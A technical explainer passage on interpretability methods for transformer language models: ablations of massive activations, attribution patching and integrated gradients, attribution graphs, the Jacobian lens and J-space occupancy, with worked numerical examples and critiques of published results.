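Setting the massive activations, at most four numbers, to zero destroyed the smaller model's performance, but replacing them with their averages did no measurable harm. Their effect therefore comes from their roughly constant value, and they cannot carry information about the question to later layers. Sun and colleagues concluded that they act as fixed biases. Later attention heads attend mostly to the tokens with massive activations, which adds a nearly constant term to the heads' output. When the team trained a model with explicit bias vectors in its attention layers, the massive activations did not develop.

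Normalisation may be one reason zeroing is so destructive. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has one entry of 2,000 and the rest are 0.2. LLaMA models divide the vector by its root mean square, which is about 31, so the small entries become 0.006. If the large entry is set to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.2 and the small entries become 1. Zeroing one coordinate therefore makes all the others about 156 times larger in the next layer's input.

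*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance there. A coordinate can therefore look important by both variance and zero ablation even when it has no information about the task. You can detect this error with mean ablation and unrelated tasks, because replacing the coordinate with its mean leaves performance intact, while zeroing it damages the unrelated tasks too.

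Later work has tested whether models need massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the fixed-value experiments to GPT-2 and Qwen. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the massive activations re-emerged inside it. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model of 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by using a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Models trained in the standard way seem to come to rely on these values for a function that other designs can provide by other means.

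### Two directions that stop a model copying

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) looked for a small subspace that a whole model needs for induction, which is the ability to continue a repeated passage by copying what followed the same token earlier. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Only copying can make the second half predictable, so Wang measured induction as the prediction loss on the first half minus the loss on the second.

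The search, reader-writer PCA, starts from the weights and not from activations. For a direction v and a matrix X through which a head reads from or writes to the stream, the score is

C² = ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²

A matrix's score for a direction v is the share of its total squared weight that lies along v. Reader-writer PCA adds up these scores for all the heads and for the token embedding, position (if the model has one) and final output matrices. It then finds the directions with the highest totals, each at right angles to the earlier ones. From the top ten, Wang chose the two most closely linked to a token's position relative to its identity, because induction has to keep track of where an earlier token occurred.

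The ablation subtracted these two directions at the input of every layer and before the final output. In the table, the first figure is the share of induction lost, and the second is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Top two principal components | Two outlier coordinates | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 57.5% / 4.2 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
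| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 71.2% / 5.1 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 36.5% / 8.4 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

The result is most convincing in GPT-2 small. The deletion raised the loss on the repeated half from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but raised the loss on the first half only from 12.56 to 12.84, so the model had stopped copying. Removing the top two principal components also raised the first-half loss, to 18.40, which indicates more general damage.

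Deleting the two directions also damaged more than induction, raising the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about five. In the same model, Wang separately applied mean ablation to a group of 30 heads, which removed 94.7% of induction and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats. Wang used the mean for the heads because zeroing also removes the constant output that later layers depend on. Deleting the two directions set their projections to zero, so part of the effect may come from removing the constant part of those projections.

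The Pythia results are much harder to interpret. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase of 8 or 9 nats leaves the model with little ability to predict any text. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the deleted plane also had a cosine of 0.84 with a direction in the plane of the outlier coordinates, compared with at most 0.08 in GPT-2 small, so the deletion may have partly repeated the outlier problem. The random control does not rule this out, because it matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. The control did show that GPT-Neo-125M was unusable, because the model lost 60–98% of its induction when Wang removed two random directions.

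The experiment tests whether the two directions are necessary for copying. They are very unlikely to be sufficient, because copying a token requires information about which of about 50,000 tokens it is, and the selection favoured directions with little of that information. More plausibly, the two directions contain positional information that the copying heads need, and other parts of the stream contain the token's identity.

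### A probe that needed 107 of 5,376 dimensions

An experiment can also zero coordinates without ablating the model. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) modifies Google's Gemma 3 27B so that each layer passes its state from one token to the next and the whole network can run up to four times per token. On a set of 198 difficult science questions, extra runs corrected some answers and made others wrong.

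Aviss trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict when another run would spoil a correct answer. Its input is the stream's 5,376 coordinates at layer 15 for the first generated token. Using the probe to decide when to stop raised the number of correct answers from 101 to 117, compared with 121 for a perfect choice of depth. Aviss then ranked the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights and zeroed the lowest-ranked ones in the probe's input. The smallest set that reproduced the result exactly had 761 coordinates. Aviss tested these one at a time and removed each one that made no difference, which left 107, or 2% of the total.

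Aviss made these changes only in the copy of the activation that the probe received, while the language model ran on its complete stream. The figure of 107 therefore measures how many coordinates a trained probe reads, not how many the model uses. The model might not use those coordinates, or it might depend on many of the 5,269 that the probe did not need. Testing what the model uses would have required zeroing the coordinates in its own stream and then running the later layers.

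The count is also a fragile measure of the probe. Keeping the top 761 coordinates gave 117 correct answers, but keeping the top 1,500 gave only 99, because the additional inputs upset the balance of the probe's weights. Testing the coordinates in a different order could have left a different set. The count also depends on the choice of axes. A linear probe on the same 107 coordinates gave 115 correct answers, yet it reads only one direction in the stream, because it computes a single weighted sum.

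There is moderate evidence that the signal extends to new questions. Aviss retrained the original type of probe repeatedly, leaving out one question each time. The probes detected 29 of the 48 held-out cases in which the model should stop (60%), compared with the 37% expected from how often they predict a stop. The linear probe on the 107 coordinates detected 39, but this comparison favours the 107 coordinates because Aviss selected them using a probe trained on all the questions, including the held-out ones.

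## How attribution estimates each direction's share

Ablation requires a separate run of the network for every part it tests. Attribution uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the parts at once, so researchers can assign every direction a share of the output in a few runs. The estimates are reliable only where the output responds almost linearly to changes in the stream.

### Attribution patching

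Let L be a number computed from the model's output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Suppose the residual stream at some layer and position is h in one run and h_other in a run on a different input. Activation patching measures how L changes when h_other replaces h. Attribution patching estimates that change without recomputing the later layers:

L(h_other) − L(h) ≈ (h_other − h)·∇L

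Here ∇L is the gradient of L at h, a vector of the rates at which L changes with each coordinate of h. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that these rates stay constant from h to h_other. If h_other is the zero vector, the formula estimates the effect of zero ablation.

Given directions v₁ to v_d that are at right angles and together cover the whole stream, the estimate splits into one term for each:

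(h_other − h)·∇L = Σᵢ [vᵢ·(h_other − h)] × [vᵢ·∇L]

The first factor is how much the projection onto vᵢ differs between the two runs, and the second is how sensitive L is to that projection. If either factor is zero, the direction gets no share.

Llama-3-8B has 1,056 heads and MLP layers, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token text would take 105,600 runs. Attribution patching needs one run on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every component and position and takes about as much compute as two more runs. Covering the model's 458,752 MLP neurons takes almost the same amount of compute. Researchers often use the estimates to make a shortlist of parts, then patch those directly.

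In the four-coordinate example, the estimate is exact for h₂. Moving h₂ from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the score by −1 × 20 = −20. The estimate for h₃ is 20 times too large. Based on the gradient, moving h₃ from 4 to 2 should lower the score by 2, but the score falls by only 0.1 because of the copy in h₄.

A direction's share can be negative or exceed 100%, because terms can have opposite signs. If one direction contributes +10 and another −8, the total is 2 and their shares are 500% and −400%. Terms from different layers shouldn't be added together, because the stream at a later layer already contains what the earlier layers wrote.

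### When single effects do not add up

Three small functions show how attribution and ablation can each go wrong. Both inputs, a and b, equal 1, and removing an input means setting it to zero. Each function gives 1 with both inputs present and 0 with both removed, so the total effect is always 1.

| Function | Drop when only a is removed | Drop when only b is removed | Drop when both are removed | Gradient estimate for each input |
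|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the product ab, the single ablations sum to 2, twice the total effect, because removing either input eliminates the whole effect. The gradient estimates also sum to 2. They would be zero if the gradient were taken at a = b = 0, so they depend on which of the two runs the gradient is taken from.

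When a and b are equal, ablating either one alone doesn't change max(a, b), because the other can substitute for it. The gradient is undefined at that point, so software has to apply a convention, such as assigning half to each input. If a were slightly larger, all the credit would go to a.

When a and b are both 1, min(1, a + b) equals 1. Their sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either input leaves the output the same and the gradient is zero. Removing one input also leaves the output at 1. Gradients and single-input ablation therefore both assign zero effect to each input, although removing both inputs reduces the output to 0.

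### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed measuring the gradient along the whole path between two states instead of at one end. For a baseline r, the share of coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂L/∂hᵢ at r + α(h − r)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the state moves in a straight line from r to h. The integral is the average gradient along that line, which researchers approximate from a modest number of points. The shares add up to L(h) − L(r), a property called completeness.

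With a baseline of a = b = 0, integrated gradients give each input of ab a share of one half, because the gradient for a is b, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path. Each input of min(1, a + b) also gets one half, because its gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 afterwards. The method corrects the double counting for ab and the missing effect for min(1, a + b).

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For max(a, b) at a = 1.01 and b = 1, integrated gradients assign 1.01 to a and nothing to b, although b could replace a almost perfectly. For the product ab, giving each input half the credit is reasonable, but it doesn't show that setting either one to zero makes the whole product zero. The path may also include vectors that the network never produces, such as one halfway between two real activations, and ablation has the same problem.

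### Saturated attention

Attention weights level off near 1, much like min(1, a + b). A head scores each position, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Once one position has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score have almost no effect on the weights.

Suppose an attention head's scores for two positions are 10 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.99995, which changes with its score at a rate of 0.000045. If a patch lowers that score from 10 to −10, attribution patching uses this rate to estimate that the weight falls by 0.0009. The weight actually falls by 0.9999, so attribution patching misses the head's switch to the other position.

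In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a correction that recomputes only the softmax step. It applies the softmax to the patched value to get the exact new attention weights, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of L with respect to them. The method still treats the rest of the network as linear, so it takes far less compute than full patching.

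Integrated gradients also works here but needs more backward passes. With ten evenly spaced points between scores of 10 and −10, it estimates a drop of 0.998.

Kramár and colleagues addressed a second failure, in which a component raises L directly but lowers it by a similar amount through later layers. The two effects nearly cancel in the gradient, so small errors determine the estimate. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

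### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace how one part of a computation leads to another on a single prompt, which a list of shares doesn't show. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the method.

The method first replaces the MLPs, whose neurons are hard to interpret, with a learned dictionary of features. Each feature reads one direction of the residual stream at its own layer. If the stream's projection onto that direction is high enough, the feature activates and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The features are trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with only a few features active at a time.

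The features don't reproduce the real MLP's output exactly, so for each prompt the method adds error nodes that contain the difference. With these nodes included, the replacement gives the same output as the original model on that prompt.

The next step freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the input to a feature t is a sum over its sources, plus a constant:

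input to t = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ + constant

Here aₛ is the activation of source s, and wₛₜ is the total strength of the paths from s to t through the stream and the frozen attention heads. Each edge of the graph is the product of the two, which is the source's contribution to the target. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. Sources can be features, error nodes or the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and the final targets are the scores of likely next tokens.

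The full graph is too large to read, so a pruning step works backwards from the output and removes the nodes and edges that influence it least along all paths. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then groups features with similar meanings by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the words "capital" and "state" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups feed features that promote the answer, "Austin". A weaker edge runs directly from Dallas to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine a two-step route with a shortcut. The graph is a hypothesis that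 has to be tested by intervening on the features. Replacing the Texas features with those of another state changed the answer to that state's capital.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They complete the sum without showing where the missing part came from, so a graph with large error nodes may omit the main mechanism. Without error nodes, the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. They also reported that the graphs gave a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples, including Dallas, are among the successes.

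Freezing attention creates a second gap. The Dallas graph can show that information about Texas reached the last position, but not why the relevant heads attended to the position that held it. When the hard part of a task is choosing the right position, as in copying from a repeated passage, such a graph leaves out most of the computation.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to attention. A head's score for two positions is a product of two linear readings, one from each position's stream. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms that involve the errors. The newer graphs show which pairs made a head attend where it did and which heads carried each edge. They still contain error nodes because they rely on learned features.

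### Counting directions with gradients

The gradient of L for one question is a single vector, so all of L's first-order sensitivity on that question lies along one direction. Gradients from many questions point in different directions, and the number of dimensions they span could measure how much of the stream a task uses.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, counted these dimensions in latent reasoning models. Such a model feeds the hidden state at its last position back in as the next input, instead of writing its intermediate steps as words. Each vector it feeds back is a latent thought. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B with about six latent thoughts per question, on GSM8K arithmetic and on a graph-hopping task, which involves following chains of statements such as "every A is a B".

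Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with thoughts, while CODI's teaches the model to compress written reasoning into them. A third model went through Coconut's training stages in a partly mixed order. The fourth, a control, used fixed, learned pause tokens in place of the feedback.

For each thought position, Aswal and colleagues stacked the loss gradients from all questions into a matrix and counted how many singular directions were needed to capture 95% of its energy (normally the sum of the squared singular values). The averages over positions were as follows.

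| Model | GPT-2, graph-hopping | GPT-2, arithmetic | Llama, graph-hopping | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 11.8 | 127.0 | 2.0 | 302.5 |
| Coconut, mixed order | 15.5 | 121.7 | 1.0 | 304.2 |
| CODI | 32.8 | 36.2 | 2.0 | 167.7 |
| Pause tokens | 16.3 | 141.6 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The stream has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, so even the highest counts are below 20% of the width. The 95% used to define these counts refers to the gradients. It would equal a share of the causal influence only if the model were linear and its activations varied equally in all directions.

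Ablation supports the count for arithmetic. Removing the gradient directions lowered the accuracy of all four GPT-2 models, while removing the same number of random directions did not. In Coconut, the gradient directions held 0.37 of the thought vector's length, and 127 random directions would hold about 0.41, so the difference in accuracy was not just due to removing more of the vector.

The graph-hopping results are more puzzling. Removing the gradient directions did not affect accuracy, but skipping Coconut's thoughts altogether also barely changed it, from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, skipping the thoughts cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Coconut's 12 sensitive directions for graph-hopping held 0.026 of the vector's length, far less than the 0.12 expected from 12 random directions.

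Yet multiplying the projections on these directions by large factors, up to 100, changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree and that the model may rely on other circuits when the thoughts are missing. Alternatively, the gradient may have found directions that can affect the output but barely do so in normal runs. The researchers acknowledge that such interventions can push the model into unnatural states.

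I would also be wary of the very low Llama counts on graph-hopping.

Those models answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly, and the usual loss has almost no gradient when a model is confident and right. A few difficult questions could therefore supply most of the energy and produce a count of one or two. For GPT-2, the team repeated the analysis with gradients for the model's own predicted answer. The published counts match the originals to the last digit, even though the two sets of subspaces overlapped by only 0.56 to 0.88, where 1 means identical, so one of the two tables is probably a copying error.

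The averages also don't show changes from one thought to the next. In GPT-2, CODI's counts on arithmetic alternated between high and low (51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13). The overlap between neighbouring subspaces averaged only 0.27, so the thoughts together depend on more directions than any single thought does.

### Rewriting a whole run as a linear map

Freezing a model's nonlinear parts, as in attribution graphs, can also turn an entire run into a linear calculation. Golden (2025) did this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, without training replacement features.

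Many operations in these models multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. The Swish function, for example, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the factor is 0.881, and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor at 0.881, the function gives the right output at x = 2 but usually the wrong one elsewhere. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 also includes the change in the factor, so it is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

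Golden froze these factors along with the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation. The output vector y is then a sum over the input tokens, where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix that depends on the whole input:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output.

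Freezing the normalisation divisor also prevents the shares from always adding up to zero. Without freezing, doubling the final stream vector h leaves the output unchanged, because normalisation divides out the factor of two. The ordinary gradient therefore satisfies h·∇L = 0, and the shares of all the directions add up to zero, even though removing the whole vector would destroy the prediction.

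Golden measured how many directions matter by computing the stable rank of each matrix, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single singular direction accounted for most of the matrix. The leading directions often had recognisable meanings. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", they corresponded to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin" and to possible continuations such as "most" and "first". The stable rank of the map from the embeddings to a layer's output was lower for deeper layers.

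These ranks do not measure how much of the stream the model needs. For any single input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² has rank one and converts x into y exactly. Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights, so their low rank is a real finding, but they hold the attention weights and Swish factors fixed, and computing those may have required many directions that the matrices do not show. The matrices also change sharply a short distance from the original input, and 100 phrases could depend on 100 different directions.

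### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of the rates at which every coordinate of one vector changes with every coordinate of another. Golden's version describes one input. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages ordinary Jacobians over many inputs to find directions with a consistent effect on what the model says. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the matrix for layer ℓ as

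J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in pretraining. Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model may say eventually as well as the next one.

To read an activation, the lens applies J_ℓ, then the model's final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U, which produces the token scores:

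lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the results gives a list of the words that the activation tends to promote. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few of these vectors with non-negative weights.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next piece of "crookedly". Readouts from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise.

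Unlike attribution on a single prompt, the J-lens averages a direction's effects across contexts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one context and keeps the direction's general tendency to promote a word. But opposite effects cancel, so a direction that raises a word's score in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero, even if the model relies on it every time.

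The older logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which is equivalent to using the identity matrix for J_ℓ. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, where little processing remains, and diverge in earlier layers.

The tuned lens uses a separate linear map for each layer, but each map is trained to match the model's final output. In the Dallas example, such a map could learn to turn an activation that represents Texas into "Austin", because the two occur together. The J-lens should give "Texas" if adding the Texas direction usually makes the model output "Texas". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer when a prompt required an unspoken intermediate step.

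### A failure on GPT-2

An independent experimenter compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 and found no advantage for the J-lens. The first test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. It gave that token a median rank in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and about the same at the other. It also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, a test that should have suited it better.

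A programming error probably doesn't explain the result. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the gradients matched direct measurements of small changes in the network. However, the experimenter averaged over only 30 sequences and then 150, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original work. The larger sample barely changed the result, but the biggest model had only 355 million parameters. Other researchers had also already found that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

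Leaving the first 16 positions of each sequence out of the averaged Jacobian improved the typical rank at early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 400. This suggests that the unusual activations at the start of a text distort the average, though the logit lens still performed better at every layer. The tests did not examine whether the J-lens can find unspoken intermediate concepts, which was its main purpose in the Claude experiments. The results are a good reason not to assume that the method works on every transformer, but they are weak evidence about larger models.

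Even a clear readout doesn't establish that the model uses the direction it was read from. Aswal and colleagues cite work by Bhatia, Blank and Nanda in which J-lens readouts suggested a strategy, but the corresponding directions did not causally support it.

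## How many concept vectors are active at once

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every vocabulary token. A model with a 100,000-token vocabulary therefore has 100,000 of these directions in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions. Together they can span the whole stream, but only a few dozen may be active at any one position.

### A small subspace and a small active set

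A toy residual stream has three axes, each named after a token: "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "legs" is (0, 1, 0) and "eight" is (0, 0, 1). If every activation is a mixture of "spider" and "legs", all the activations lie in a two-dimensional subspace, and PCA finds two components. If every activation still mixes two tokens but the pair changes from position to position, PCA finds three components, even though the active set at each position has only two vectors.

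Suppose also that the weights in each mixture can't be negative. With one vector allowed at a time, the possible activations form three half-lines from the origin. With two allowed, they form three wedges, each a quarter of a plane. Half-lines and wedges are both cones, meaning they contain every positive multiple of each of their points.

The three wedges form a union of cones. This union isn't a subspace, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each lie in a wedge but their sum, (1, 1, 1), doesn't. The wedges also have no volume, even though the three vectors span the whole space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) avoids the word "subspace" for sets of this kind.

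The number of cones grows very quickly with vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 10¹⁰⁰ different sets of 25 tokens, and each set has its own 25-dimensional cone.

### The J-space and its decomposition

A point in the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

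The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the difference between the two is the non-J-space component. The limit k is usually 25 or less, and the paper calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. (The formal definition in its appendix uses the span of each set of vectors, which would also permit negative weights. The main text and the decomposition itself require non-negative ones.)

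Finding the nearest point exactly would mean trying every set of k vectors, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses a closely related procedure, matching pursuit:

1. Find the J-lens vector that has the largest dot product with the remainder, which at the start is the whole activation.
2. Add it to the active set and refit all the weights, keeping them non-negative, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the activation.
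3. Subtract the sum from the activation to get a new remainder, and repeat until the set has k vectors.

Gradient pursuit saves computation by adjusting the weights with a gradient step instead of solving for them exactly.

For the activation h = (3, 2, 0.5), the procedure picks "spider" first and "legs" second. Those two vectors account for 98% of the squared length of h and leave a remainder of (0, 0, 0.5).

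If we add a fourth token, "web", with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), its dot product with h is 3.6, the largest of the four, so the procedure picks it first. The remainder is (0.12, −0.16, 0.5), so the procedure picks "eight" second, and the two together account for 99.7% of h's squared length. The list of active concepts has changed from "spider" and "legs" to "web" and "eight", even though the activation is the same.

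Taking the tokens with the largest dot products would give "web" and "spider", which largely repeat each other. Pursuit reduces this redundancy by subtracting the part of h already accounted for before choosing the next token. The answer still isn't unique, because two different sets of three vectors add up to exactly h: 3 "spider" + 2 "legs" + 0.5 "eight", or 3.33 "web" + 0.33 "spider" + 0.5 "eight".

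### About 25 active vectors

Any large dictionary will partly fit an activation by chance. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to a given vector accounts for about 0.5% of its squared length, and the best 25 together account for roughly 9%. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compare the J-lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. They define occupancy as the number of vectors at which one more J-lens vector improves the reconstruction less than one more random direction does.

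In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy was near zero through the first third of the network. The median across positions then rose to around 25 vectors and stayed near that level from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. In each of the five middle layers shown, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random control when the number of vectors was set to that layer's median.

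*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions. At any one position in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, 25 vectors span only 0.6% of them. Across positions, though, the active vectors may come from almost anywhere in the stream.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured occupancy in two transformers with a different architecture, in which the same layers run several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and each pass had a separate band of occupied layers. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, and its occupancy stayed flat across the repetitions.

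The figure of 25 marks the point where J-lens vectors stop doing better than chance. A weakly active concept may fall below that point and still affect the output. The random control may also be too easy to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a dictionary weighted towards high-variance directions will outperform uniformly random directions even if its tokens have nothing to do with the text. Random directions with a matching covariance would be a stricter test. Gurnee and colleagues used a covariance-matched baseline in a separate analysis of sparse autoencoder features, but they describe the occupancy control only as random directions.

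### Are the early layers empty?

The near-zero occupancy in the first third of the network could come from the model or from the lens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) relates each J-lens vector to the singular directions of the averaged Jacobian J. If w is a token's vector in the unembedding matrix, its J-lens vector is

Jᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·w) vᵢ

where vᵢ and uᵢ are the input and output singular directions and σᵢ are the singular values. If only a few singular values are large, the vectors for all 100,000 tokens crowd into the few corresponding input directions.

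A dictionary whose vectors span only a few directions can't reconstruct much of an activation, whatever concepts the activation contains. The J-lens vectors have this limitation in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they collapse into a small subspace. About a third of the way through the network, they spread out to span most of the residual stream, and occupancy rises at the same depth.

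Distance from the output probably contributes to the collapse. Wang and Reid note that an averaged Jacobian is informative only where the Jacobians of individual prompts agree, and that across tens of layers these differ and mostly cancel when averaged. They found that some apparent trends with depth came from the distance between a layer and the lens's target rather than from changes in the model's representations.

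Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, but they ran one test that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does seem to change at that depth, although the earlier layers could still contain concepts in a form the lens can't read.

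### Lists of related and unrelated words

To measure capacity more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma they ranked the vocabulary with the J-lens and counted a list word as present if it reached the top 25 at any middle layer. (This 25 is a cut-off they chose, and has no connection with the 25 active vectors.)

| List | Words present at a comma |
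|---|---|
| Unrelated words, best rank across the middle layers | About 6 of those read so far |
| Unrelated words, one layer (79% of the depth) | 1 or 2 of those read so far |
| Words from one category, best rank across the middle layers | Nearly all 80, including words not yet read |

With unrelated words, the number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. The paper attributes the difference between six words and one or two to the model storing different concepts in different layers. Part of the difference may simply come from taking the best rank over many layers, which gives every word more chances to pass the cut-off.

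When the words were related, the readout filled up almost immediately. After only "shark", it contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Those words hadn't appeared in the input, so the readout can't be a memory of them. Most likely, the stream represents the category, and the vectors of its members all overlap with that representation. The total of nearly 80 also depends on combining layers, because each layer contributes only its top 25 words.

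When a list switched from eight animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed in the readout throughout its block and disappeared within the first few words of the next.

None of these figures measures how much of a list the model can remember. A word that is no longer in the residual stream at the current comma may still be present at the position where the model read it, and attention heads can retrieve it from there.

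How many concepts are active at once also depends on the kind of content. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, one appeared in the top 10 at 46% of the tokens where the other did, close to the 53% expected if they were independent. When one was an arithmetic problem, the concept and the computed answer appeared there together only 9% of the time, against an expected 29%. This difference is hard to explain if the model has a fixed number of interchangeable slots.

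### Why 25 vectors are not 25 ideas

Several J-lens vectors can stand for the same idea. For one feature for the concept of a limit, the top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and the fragment "lím". Each has its own vector, and the decomposition may use more than one of them. A word with several meanings, however, has only one vector.

The count also depends on how one decides whether a concept is active. *Gathered, Not Admitted* compared a concept's weight in the sparse decomposition with its rank in the J-lens readout. The rank correlation was only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations, so the decomposition's count of 25 vectors and the ranking's count of six words measure different quantities. Wang and Reid report that two results based on each readout's top eight tokens disappeared when they used the sparse decomposition.

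A list of active vectors also doesn't show how the concepts are related. It could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which number belongs to which animal. *A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether the J-space contains this kind of information by training probes to recover entities' roles. Across a wide range of probe settings, the best accuracy from the J-space was 0.645, while a random subspace of the same size gave 0.678 to 0.724. At one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the two tied. If the model represents these relations, they don't appear to be concentrated in the J-space.

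### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

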